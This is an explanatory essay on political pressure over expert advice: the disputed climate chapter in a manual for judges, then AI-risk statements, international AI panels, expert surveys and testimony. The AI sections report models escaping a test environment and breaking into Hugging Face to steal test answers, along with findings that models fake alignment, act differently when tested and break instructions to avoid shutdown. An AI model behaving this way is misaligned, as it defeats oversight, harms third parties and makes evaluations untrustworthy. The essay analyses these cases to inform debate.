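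The National Academies refused to follow and kept the chapter on their website. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended it in the Wall Street Journal on 7 March. By then the chapter's opponents were starting to target the National Academies' funding. In March, Republican attorneys general asked the Trump administration to revoke federal grants, according to Lesley Clark's *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (2026). In May, House Republicans asked the administration to investigate whether to bar the National Academies from all federal funding. Around 20 July, President Trump attacked the National Academies' climate guidance on social media as "biased", "fraudulent" and "misleading" (quoted in Mogensen's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual*, 2026). He ordered officials in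 charge of grants and contracts to examine the National Academies' funding.

On 7 August the Academy took the chapter down. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) explained that questions about how the chapter was produced warranted an independent review, which would not consider "the validity of climate science". A spokesperson told Clark that the review should finish by the fall, but the Academy did not say who would conduct it. It appears to have announced no result by early December.

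### The argument over the science

The chapter's named authors were Jessica Wentz, a legal scholar, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist. Both have ties to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University. Wentz and Horton (2026) answered the attorneys general point by point in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"*.

| Complaint by the attorneys general | Reply by Wentz and Horton |
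|---|---|
| The chapter calls human-caused warming "unequivocal", which would doom any party that disagreed | This is the IPCC's conclusion, the only one the chapter treats as settled, and they know of no current case in which anyone contests it |
| It ignores dissenters, such as the group that wrote a 2025 report for the Energy Department | The administration picked that group's five members, who met in secret and published without peer review; a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that forming the group this way was illegal |
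| It tells judges to ask whether the IPCC accepts an expert's methods | Acceptance among scientists is one of the *Daubert* factors, and the chapter adds that newer research may contradict the IPCC |
| It gives judges a three-part test for deciding whether emissions caused an injury | The passage lists three things a judge "could" consider when an expert applies a regional pattern to one place |

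Wentz and Horton have the stronger case on most of these points. On the cause of warming, the attorneys general asked for the kind of balance that once misled newspaper readers. David Faigman, a law school dean, told Eos that a chapter on the measles vaccine would have no obligation to include "anti-vaxxers".

Their case is weaker on attribution. The chapter stated that "confidence in extreme-event attribution" had advanced significantly, and finished the sentence with a quotation from the IPCC. Pielke, in *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges* (2026), checked the original and found that the IPCC was describing confidence about "past and future changes in weather and climate extremes". Elsewhere in the same assessment, the IPCC said that the evidence linking changes in extremes to human influence had strengthened, but that finding concerns trends over decades, whereas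 a lawsuit may concern one storm. A judge who relied on the chapter's sentence would have overestimated how firmly the IPCC endorsed the plaintiffs' most important kind of evidence.

The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society urged the Center to restore the chapter. Dozens of contributors to other parts of the manual also condemned the chapter's removal. McNutt based her defence on the review process, writing that an oversight committee of judges and scientists had read the draft and that a separate group of judges and scientists had then reviewed it anonymously.

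This was a reasonable answer to the charge that the chapter was propaganda, though those reviewers evidently missed the altered quotation. It did not address a complaint about who had written the chapter, because reviewers judge the text and usually can't tell who else worked on it.

### Michael Burger's part in the chapter

Michael Burger directs the Sabin Center and also works with Sher Edling, the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. The attorneys general had noticed that Wentz and Horton thanked him in a footnote. In his March article, Pielke went further and called Burger the chapter's ghost author.

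Pielke compared the chapter with a 185-page law review article from 2020 by Burger, the lead author, and his co-authors Wentz and Horton. Using Anthropic's model Claude, he calculated that copied or lightly reworded passages made up 41% to 48% of the text in the two sections on attribution, and he published a spreadsheet of examples for readers to check. Wentz and Horton had disclosed the borrowing in another footnote, which says that they adapted and sometimes excerpted their earlier work. But a judge would have had to look up the article, and then its lead author, to discover that a lawyer for climate plaintiffs had helped to write it.

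Calling Burger a "ghost author" was a stretch on that evidence. Pielke argued that Burger met two of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' criteria for authorship, but the committee requires an author to meet all four, including final approval of the text. Researchers also often reuse passages from papers they co-wrote.

The House Judiciary Committee's interim report of 30 September 2026 contained emails that made the complaint much stronger. *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) quotes them. In December 2022 a senior adviser at the National Academies invited Burger to write the chapter and told him that the 2020 article contained much of the necessary information. Burger accepted, proposed Wentz and Horton as co-authors, and disclosed that he represented governments in climate lawsuits.

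In March 2023 the committee overseeing the manual thanked Burger for his candour but decided it was "inadvisable for Mike to author it", and asked Wentz and Horton to continue. The committee also wanted the chapter to reflect how hard it is to attribute climate change and its effects to specific sources, and warned that bias towards legal positions "might inadvertently surface" in that discussion. Burger continued to help draft and edit the chapter, in what he described as a "behind the scenes" role.

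This is a serious fault. The overseers had spotted the conflict of interest, but their remedy only took Burger's name off the chapter. His two collaborators still adapted its most contested sections from his article. In fairness to Burger, the quoted emails show that the committee ruled him out as an author, but not that it forbade him to comment on drafts, and the chapter did thank him. But judges reading it could not have known that its overseers had thought him too involved in the litigation to write it. Pielke asked in March whether the chapter's defenders would accept a tobacco chapter ghostwritten by a tobacco company's lawyer, and few of them would.

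Wentz told ProPublica that she had never been a witness or a lawyer in a climate lawsuit, and that the critics were acting in bad faith. The ten-page defence, which appeared seven months before the emails, doesn't mention Burger, although the attorneys general had already raised his connection to the chapter. Burger declined to comment to ProPublica.

The evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Republican staff chose which emails to publish, and Pielke has long criticised the use of event attribution in court. *A Climate of Bias* (2026), the House Judiciary Committee's notice for a hearing on 19 November, lists only two witnesses: McCuskey, who had led the campaign against the chapter, and an employee of a Texas think tank. Neither was a climate scientist or represented the National Academies.

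Pielke also sees the chapter as part of a large, organised effort to turn neutral institutions into stealth advocates for climate lawsuits. The emails he quotes don't establish that, and one of them counts against it, because people running such a scheme probably wouldn't have told Burger to step aside.

None of this makes the chapter's account of global warming wrong. Hundreds of researchers with no part in any lawsuit have reached the same conclusion about its cause. Burger's involvement matters more in the sections on attribution, where the authors had to choose which studies to present and how much doubt to express. The Center removed the whole chapter, including the explanation of the greenhouse effect, when it could have withdrawn only those sections for revision. Wentz warned that people would use the removal to suggest that scientists still disagree about the basic facts.

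### Two other reports under pressure

The National Academies published two other climate reports in the same period, and both provoked congressional investigations even though neither had a problem as clear as Burger's.

The first concerned the endangerment finding, a 2009 ruling by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. American limits on emissions from cars and power stations depended on it. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed to repeal the finding and published the Energy Department report to support the repeal. The National Academies responded with a self-funded consensus study, which they finished in about six weeks, in time for the EPA to consider it. In September 2025 the study's committee concluded that the evidence of present and future harm was "beyond scientific dispute".

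James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, had written to McNutt about the National Academies' work on 3 September, before the study appeared. Almost a year later he was still demanding documents. *Comer Demands National Academy of Sciences Turn Over Withheld Documents* (2026), a statement reposted on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science, accuses the National Academies of intending to influence Congress, the courts and federal agencies. That is weak evidence of bias, because advising the government is the National Academies' job. The administration repealed the endangerment finding despite the study. By the measures used for the earlier cases, the study gave the public accurate information but did not change the policy.

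The second report reviewed attribution science itself. Its panel of 15 academics and federal scientists had worked on it for more than two years, and they came under pressure before they had finished. Hiar and colleagues found that Argus Insight, an opposition research firm whose founders include former Trump aides, had sent at least nine open records requests to public universities where panel members worked. Argus asked for the emails of the chair and other members, including any exchanged with certain academics and lawyers. Two people left the panel because of the scrutiny.

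Records requests are legal, and the House emails show that correspondence can expose a real conflict. But the requests can also drive people off a panel, much as tobacco companies could veto members of the 1964 smoking committee, without anyone openly objecting to them. Members who dislike political fights are probably the first to leave. They are also the members a panel on a disputed subject most needs to keep, because those who remain may be more committed to a side.

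The National Academies' report, released on 16 July 2026, found growing evidence linking climate change to disasters (Harvey and Hiar, 2026). The House science committee threatened a subpoena the same day, POLITICO reported. *New Landmark National Academies Report Affirms the Science Behind Holding Polluters Accountable* (Common Dreams, 2026), an advocacy group's press release, called the report an "existential blow" to the oil industry's deception. Doug Kysar, a Yale law professor who co-wrote material on attribution evidence for the Environmental Law Institute's programme for judges, thought only that the report "might matter in litigation".

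Five days later, *High-Profile Report Linking Extreme Weather to Human-Caused Climate Change Lists Lawyer* (Catenacci, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reported that the acknowledgments named a lawyer and several researchers with ties to the climate lawsuits. This is a much weaker complaint than the one about Burger. Committees gather information from many people, including interested ones, and ought to name them, and being thanked doesn't show that someone helped write the conclusions.

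### What better rules could have prevented

Fuller disclosure would have helped, but only partly. Burger disclosed his conflict of interest to the overseers, but the chapter did not disclose it to judges. It could have opened with a sentence explaining that a lawyer for climate plaintiffs had co-written its main source on attribution and worked on the drafts. Readers could then have allowed for this, and the House committee would have had no secret to reveal. But a reference book for judges should not need such a warning. It would have been better to choose different authors in 2023, when the overseers already knew about the conflict and had nearly three years left before publication.

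The public comment period that the National Academies hold for consensus studies might have prompted the overseers to do so, but the rule doesn't obviously cover people whom a committee asks to write one chapter of a manual. If the Academies had published the names of three collaborators from a centre that promotes climate litigation and asked for comments, someone would almost certainly have objected.

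Few people know both climate science and the law on using it in court, so avoiding every conflict of interest would have excluded some of the expertise needed, as the ban on public positions did for the 1964 smoking committee. The National Academies could have asked climate scientists with no part in the lawsuits to explain attribution and a retired judge to discuss the law.

Reviewers with opposing views could have improved the chapter, but not if they were all people who doubt that humans are warming the planet. Someone who accepts the basic science and defends companies in court, or a statistician sceptical of claims about single events, would have been more useful. Either would have had good reason to check the IPCC quotation. Explaining how each side might use the evidence would also have helped. One commenter on Pielke's March article praised the manual's chapter on multiple regression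 for showing how both employers and employees use the method in discrimination cases, and found nothing similar in the climate chapter.

Even a flawless chapter would probably have drawn an attack. The attorneys general objected to the statement that humans are warming the climate, which no accurate chapter could have left out. They wrote their letter eight months before the emails came out, and Comer investigated the September 2025 study though nothing comparable had been found. Better procedures wouldn't have satisfied opponents who stood to lose from the findings, but would have reduced the number of fair complaints, which matters to judges and journalists who are still making up their minds.

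The National Academies depend heavily on federal contracts, and a ban on receiving them would be devastating. More independent funding would have made Trump's threat less frightening. The National Academies paid for the September 2025 study themselves, so they could begin it without asking an administration that wanted the opposite answer. But their own money did not prevent subpoenas or records requests. It also would not have saved the version of the chapter that most judges use, because the Center removed that version, and the attorneys general had urged Congress to consider cutting the Center's funding. Relying on private donors also raises suspicions, and Pielke thinks the National Academies should not accept money from billionaires or their foundations.

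The Academy had good grounds for a review but began it at a bad time. Its staff had invited Burger in 2022, and Pielke published his comparison in March 2026. The Academy could have opened an inquiry then, named the people conducting it and left the chapter online with a note about Burger's role. That would also have been consistent with the National Academies' published commitment not to remove work that has passed review. Instead, it acted less than three weeks after the president threatened its funding, so outsiders can't tell how much it was responding to the evidence and how much to the threat.

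## AI risk: joint statements, international panels and expert disagreement

The climate chapter could draw on decades of IPCC reports. Researchers who worry about AI risk have much less to cite. The first full international assessment of AI safety appeared only in January 2025, and since 2023 these researchers have mostly reached the public through joint statements.

### Four joint statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work). In July 2026 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the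 Frontier".

| Statement | Request | Who signed | What a signature commits one to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months | Members of the public and many AI researchers | An immediate, temporary halt |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | Researchers, company heads and other public figures | The view that the risk deserves attention |
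| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Members of the public, scientists, politicians and religious leaders | A ban of indefinite length |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | Employees of AI companies | Preparing to slow down, without saying whether to do it |

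The pause letter asked for the most specific action, but no leading laboratory took it. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some of the listed signatories denied having signed. The Great Barrington Declaration also had false signatures, including one from "Dr Johnny Bananas".

Signatories of the extinction statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Both a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1% and one who put it at 50% could sign it, because even a 1% chance of everyone dying deserves attention. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and their companies continued to build more capable models. Many people learned from the statement that some of the field's leading researchers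 took extinction seriously, but not how many researchers did or how likely they thought it was.

More than 50,000 people soon signed the superintelligence statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They wanted the ban to last until most scientists agreed that companies could develop superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported doing so. This would give scientific agreement a formal role in deciding what companies may build. The signatories did not say who would measure the agreement or how much would be enough.

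### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the new systems. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

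The list had 1,134 signatories in a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day. Of these, 267 were anonymous and 533 worked for Anthropic. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but also a recruiter and a content producer. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). Andrew Trask compared an early count with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter shows agreement only among the people who signed, although one observer told Nolan that it showed "strong consensus" across the industry. Nobody knows what the people who didn't sign thought, or whether most of them had been asked.

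Even the signatories agreed on little beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of the comments they left on the letter's website. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

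The vague wording made this possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises the organisers for not spelling out the danger, since a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. He also reproduces a clause-by-clause criticism by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Soares complains that readers will take "address emerging risks" to mean models that hack companies today, while many signatories mean future systems that could replace humanity.

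Both men seem to be right, because they judge the letter by different standards. The wording won support for a policy, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But readers can't learn from the letter how much danger these employees think we are in.

### Two international panels

Two bodies now assess research on AI for governments. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report. After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Bengio appoints the writers and senior advisers, under rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. A panel with representatives from thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) advises him on the text, but its members do not approve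 it line by line, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) requires the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and lets them note a dissenting view in the report if the differences persist. They summarise evidence and make no policy recommendations. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) list a writing group for the 2026 edition from universities, research institutes and nonprofits, with nobody from an AI company.

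The General Assembly created the newer body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 seats (Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General*). No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer (United Nations, *Open Call for Candidates*). Members serve in a personal capacity and, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, without pay.

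In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel therefore began without the support of the country with about three-quarters of the world's leading AI computing power. At the same meeting Britain urged the members to agree on and publish rules for handling differences of opinion.

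The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March and released its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. The report contains a disclaimer that the text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that none of them is expected to endorse every point. The members do not say which points lacked full support, so readers can't tell how many members doubted a given finding.

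Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that this hides the disagreements the panel was supposed to document. They recommend publishing the rules for reaching conclusions and stating how confident the members are in each finding. This criticism is fair, and the panel could use the IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty as a model. Their complaint that the report concentrates on catastrophic risk is less convincing, because only two of its eight main findings deal with control or deception at any length. The others cover subjects such as neglected languages, education, deepfakes and children's rights.

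### The UN panel on control

The panel's most important findings on AI risk concern agents, which are AI systems that plan and act on their own using tools such as web browsers. The panel found that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as companies give them more freedom, and that current methods of oversight can't adequately manage this risk. A model could pass a safety evaluation and still be dangerous, because it might pretend to accept its training, pursue goals that nobody gave it, or recognise the test and behave differently.

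The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions and reported growing evidence that some already disobey. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel concluded that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

It gave no probability for this, but listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not among these examples, although experts' estimates of its likelihood differ enormously. Readers could easily take the omission to mean the question is more settled than it is.

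The panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the evidence lags behind the technology and may arrive too late for them to act on it. For example, if a government wants proof that AI systems can escape human control before it restricts them, the clearest proof would be a system that had already escaped.

The dilemma is real, but the same reasoning would have applied to recombinant DNA, where the feared harm never occurred, so a government can't use it to decide how much precaution is justified. The biologists handled their version of the dilemma by starting with strict rules and relaxing them as test results came in. The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests ways to get evidence sooner, such as independent testing, accident reports and monitoring of systems after release.

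The General Assembly told the panel to inform policy without prescribing it and to leave out military uses of AI. The panel mostly complied, though it wrote that AI agents are "a step change that demands action". Because of the military exclusion, it did not assess autonomous weapons, so its report is not a complete account of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

### What surveys of experts have found

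The best-known estimates come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in late 2023. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15%. In one question, it asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

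The two figures differ because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median, the middle of the list, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 16.4%. Without the 80% answer, the mean would fall to 9.3% but the median would stay at 5%. The median is therefore a better guide to a typical researcher's view, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried researchers are. Reporting either figure alone leaves out how widely the answers varied.

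The wording also affected the answers. The median rose to 10% when the question referred specifically to people's inability to control AI. Careful estimates would not have risen, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The response rate was 15%, so the sample may have contained too many worried researchers or too few. The survey is also out of date, because the researchers answered before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

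Other groups have given much lower figures. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4%. However, those records cover questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

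A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered a shorter period and a much wider range of harm. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, they gave an average estimate of at least 10% for 18 of the risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons, deceiving people or spreading copies of itself.

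"Catastrophe" in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting AI to kill anyone. The 21.5% is also a mean, and it covers misuse and accidents as well as loss of control. Comparing it with the 5% from 2023 therefore doesn't show that experts have become four times as worried about extinction.

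The answers also look odd when combined. Even in a scenario with practical safety measures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be above 70% (1 − 0.95²⁴). The risks overlap heavily, so the figure their answers imply is lower. But some experts may have been reluctant to give very small probabilities for so many risks.

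The participants were volunteers rather than a random sample of AI researchers, and many became co-authors of the paper. At least four of those co-authors also belong to the International AI Safety Report's writing group. The study is good evidence that a large group of informed people considers serious harm from AI plausible in the near future, but it can't show what percentage of AI researchers agree, which a consensus message would need.

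### What the disagreement is about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* divides experts into two camps: those who see AI as a tool that people can control, and those who see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The experts disagreed mainly about how the technology will behave, but 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

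Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs of arguments had incompatible conclusions. The two sides differed over forecasts and over what would cause what, but rarely over present facts. Disagreements about AI companionship involved values and definitions much more, such as whether a friendship with a machine counts as a real one.

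The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether advanced AI can be kept safe. LeCun expects advances to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody gains a lasting advantage, and expects defences to improve alongside attacks. He expects people's own AI assistants to block hostile AIs that try to manipulate them, much as spam filters block junk email. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that keeping a superintelligent system safe for ever would require software with no bugs for a century or more, which nobody has ever produced. He argues that this is harder if the system can rewrite itself, and that nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

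Yampolskiy and LeCun are partly answering different questions. Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can guarantee AI safety, but this doesn't show that disaster is likely, since nobody can guarantee the safety of aircraft either. LeCun's defences may stop many attacks and still fail to stop a catastrophic one. They differ most on whether people would get a chance to learn from the first serious failure.

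The study's podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, and language models supplied many of the premises that speakers had left unstated, although two people checked the results for thirty speakers. Still, its findings are consistent with an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, in which sceptics and worried experts discussed the question for weeks and their views hardly converged.

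The best-developed sceptical position is "AI as normal technology", the title of a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI, like electricity, may improve quickly, but that businesses and governments will take decades to reorganise around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That leaves time to find and fix problems. They also reject the assumption that a more capable system must escape control, since people already manage powerful machines with audits, monitoring, restricted access and emergency stops. They would rather strengthen society's defences than limit who may build AI, because limits would concentrate power in a few companies or governments.

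Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or factories overnight, but it is less reassuring about AI research, because the companies that build AI can adopt it immediately. The UN panel cites a report that AI already generates 75% of developers' new code. If the danger comes from AI rapidly improving AI inside a laboratory, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

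The break-in at Hugging Face shows why new evidence does not quickly settle the disagreement. Worried researchers can point out that the models attacked another company without anyone telling them to, while sceptics can point out that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself with ordinary security work. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two groups disagree about which will still apply to much more capable systems.

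No survey has directly measured agreement on all the main questions. Judging by the UN panel's findings and by what the two sides rarely contest, most experts agree that:

- AI capabilities have improved quickly and are still improving;
- AI models sometimes deceive people or break instructions, at least in tests;
- nobody has a reliable way to guarantee control of highly autonomous systems;
- governments and the public depend too much on safety tests that companies design for their own products.

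They do not agree on:

- how likely AI is to cause extinction or permanent loss of control, with estimates from well below 1% to above 90%;
- how soon AI could automate AI research, and how much faster progress would then become;
- whether people could recover from a first serious failure;
- whether ordinary security and regulation would be enough;
- whether governments should slow development now, prepare to do so later or do neither.

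### How independent the experts are

Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN panel. Many of the people who know most about these systems therefore work for the companies that sell them, and often own shares in those companies. They may play down dangers to avoid regulation, or exaggerate them because a dangerous product sounds powerful and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. Experts outside the companies have interests too, since many AI safety groups depend on a few donors who already consider the risk grave.

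"Pacing the Frontier" is best read as a position that the two leading companies found acceptable, rather than as an employee revolt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This doesn't make the signatories insincere, and a real slowdown could cost them money.

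A different problem with the international panels is that the same few people write much of the material. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a document on priorities for safety research. Its two lead writers also belong to the Safety Report's writing group, and its steering committee includes a member from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The UN panel cites the Safety Report as its source for the evidence dilemma. When the three documents agree, a reader may wrongly think that three independent groups have reached the same conclusion.

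Bengio also signed the first three joint statements. Luther Terry's rule for the smoking committee would have kept him off any of these panels, but it would also have excluded much of the field's expertise. Bengio's views are at least public. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel has published no declarations of interest for its members, some of whom come from the private sector. The panel names its donors, three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much they gave or on what conditions. It could easily be as open as its critics. They disclose that one of them sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and their publisher discloses that it has also taken Omidyar money.

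The panels also depend on AI companies for evidence. The UN panel warned that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Yet its own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, as Tucker and colleagues point out, and it does not explain how it corrects for this. Outsiders can't check some of this evidence. One way to tell whether a model is being honest is to examine its internal activity, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them access.

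## AI researchers as witnesses in legislatures and in court

Legislators and jurors are more likely to hear about AI risk from a company head or a professor who answers questions for an hour or two than from an international panel's report, which few of them will read. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, has addressed the US Senate, California's lawmakers and a federal jury. The rules about what he could say differed each time.

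### The Senate hearings of 2023

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, held the best-known hearings.

| Hearing | Witness | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | An agency to license the most capable models, with safety tests and outside audits |
| May 2023 | Christina Montgomery, IBM | Rules for risky uses of AI, not for the technology itself |
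| May 2023 | Gary Marcus, New York University | A safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Compulsory testing of new models, secure supply chains for chips, and money for research on measuring risk |
| July 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Much more public safety research, and national and international regulation |
| July 2023 | Stuart Russell, Berkeley | A regulator that could take systems off the market for breaking basic rules, such as a ban on copying themselves |
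| September 2023 | William Dally, Nvidia | Rules matched to the risk of each use |

In May the senators almost missed the main subject, the risk of human extinction. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman replied about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not told them his worst fear. When pressed, Altman said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but he didn't mention extinction, though he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

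All three of the July witnesses had signed it too. Anyone who watched only that hearing would not have learned that the field was divided. Senators heard the other side in September, when Dally told the same subcommittee that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction". A week later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the open release of models before the Senate Intelligence Committee. But both men worked for companies with a lot to lose from licensing, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on and Meta was releasing its models openly. The senators would have learned more from an academic sceptic testifying alongside Russell and Bengio.

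A committee's choice of witnesses usually reflects its leaders' plans more than scientific opinion. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Republican Ted Cruz, held a hearing on winning the AI race and invited four company executives and no academics. Altman, one of the four, said this time that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

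Amodei's most alarming testimony in 2023 was about biological weapons. He said that Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts and found that existing models could supply some of the hard steps in making one, though incompletely. He predicted that models might supply all the missing steps within two or three years. The senators could not check the finding because Anthropic had not published the details. Amodei accurately presented the prediction as an extrapolation. Three years later, the UN's scientific panel still had no confident answer on this.

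### The letters about SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

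Russell, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the governor and legislative leaders in August, calling the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped to start the modern AI boom, argued against it in Fortune that week. Academics at several University of California campuses signed a letter opposing it, largely because they feared companies would stop releasing open models.

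Some of the arguments were technical. Supporters thought the next generation of models could pose severe risks, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. AI researchers were the right people to make that forecast, though they disagreed among themselves. Opponents argued that the cost of training a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. This argument was fairly strong, since a small model trained on the right biological data could be riskier than a large chatbot.

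Li also warned that the shutdown requirement would deter developers from releasing open models, because they can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. But legislators had already limited the requirement to models still under the developer's control, as anyone could check by reading the bill. Liability was a stronger reason for concern, since a company might still have feared being sued over what others did with its model.

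The predictions that the bill would drive away start-ups or cripple university research were economic. Computer scientists have no special expertise in how investors respond to regulation, and hardly any university could spend $100 million on training a model. Calling the bill a "bare minimum" was a political judgement about how much cost and delay the risk justified. The signatories' scientific reputations lent weight to all these claims, and few readers would have distinguished between them.

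Both camps also had money at stake. Li had just founded an AI company, World Labs, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. The lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks had co-founded a company that might have sold safety testing to developers. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

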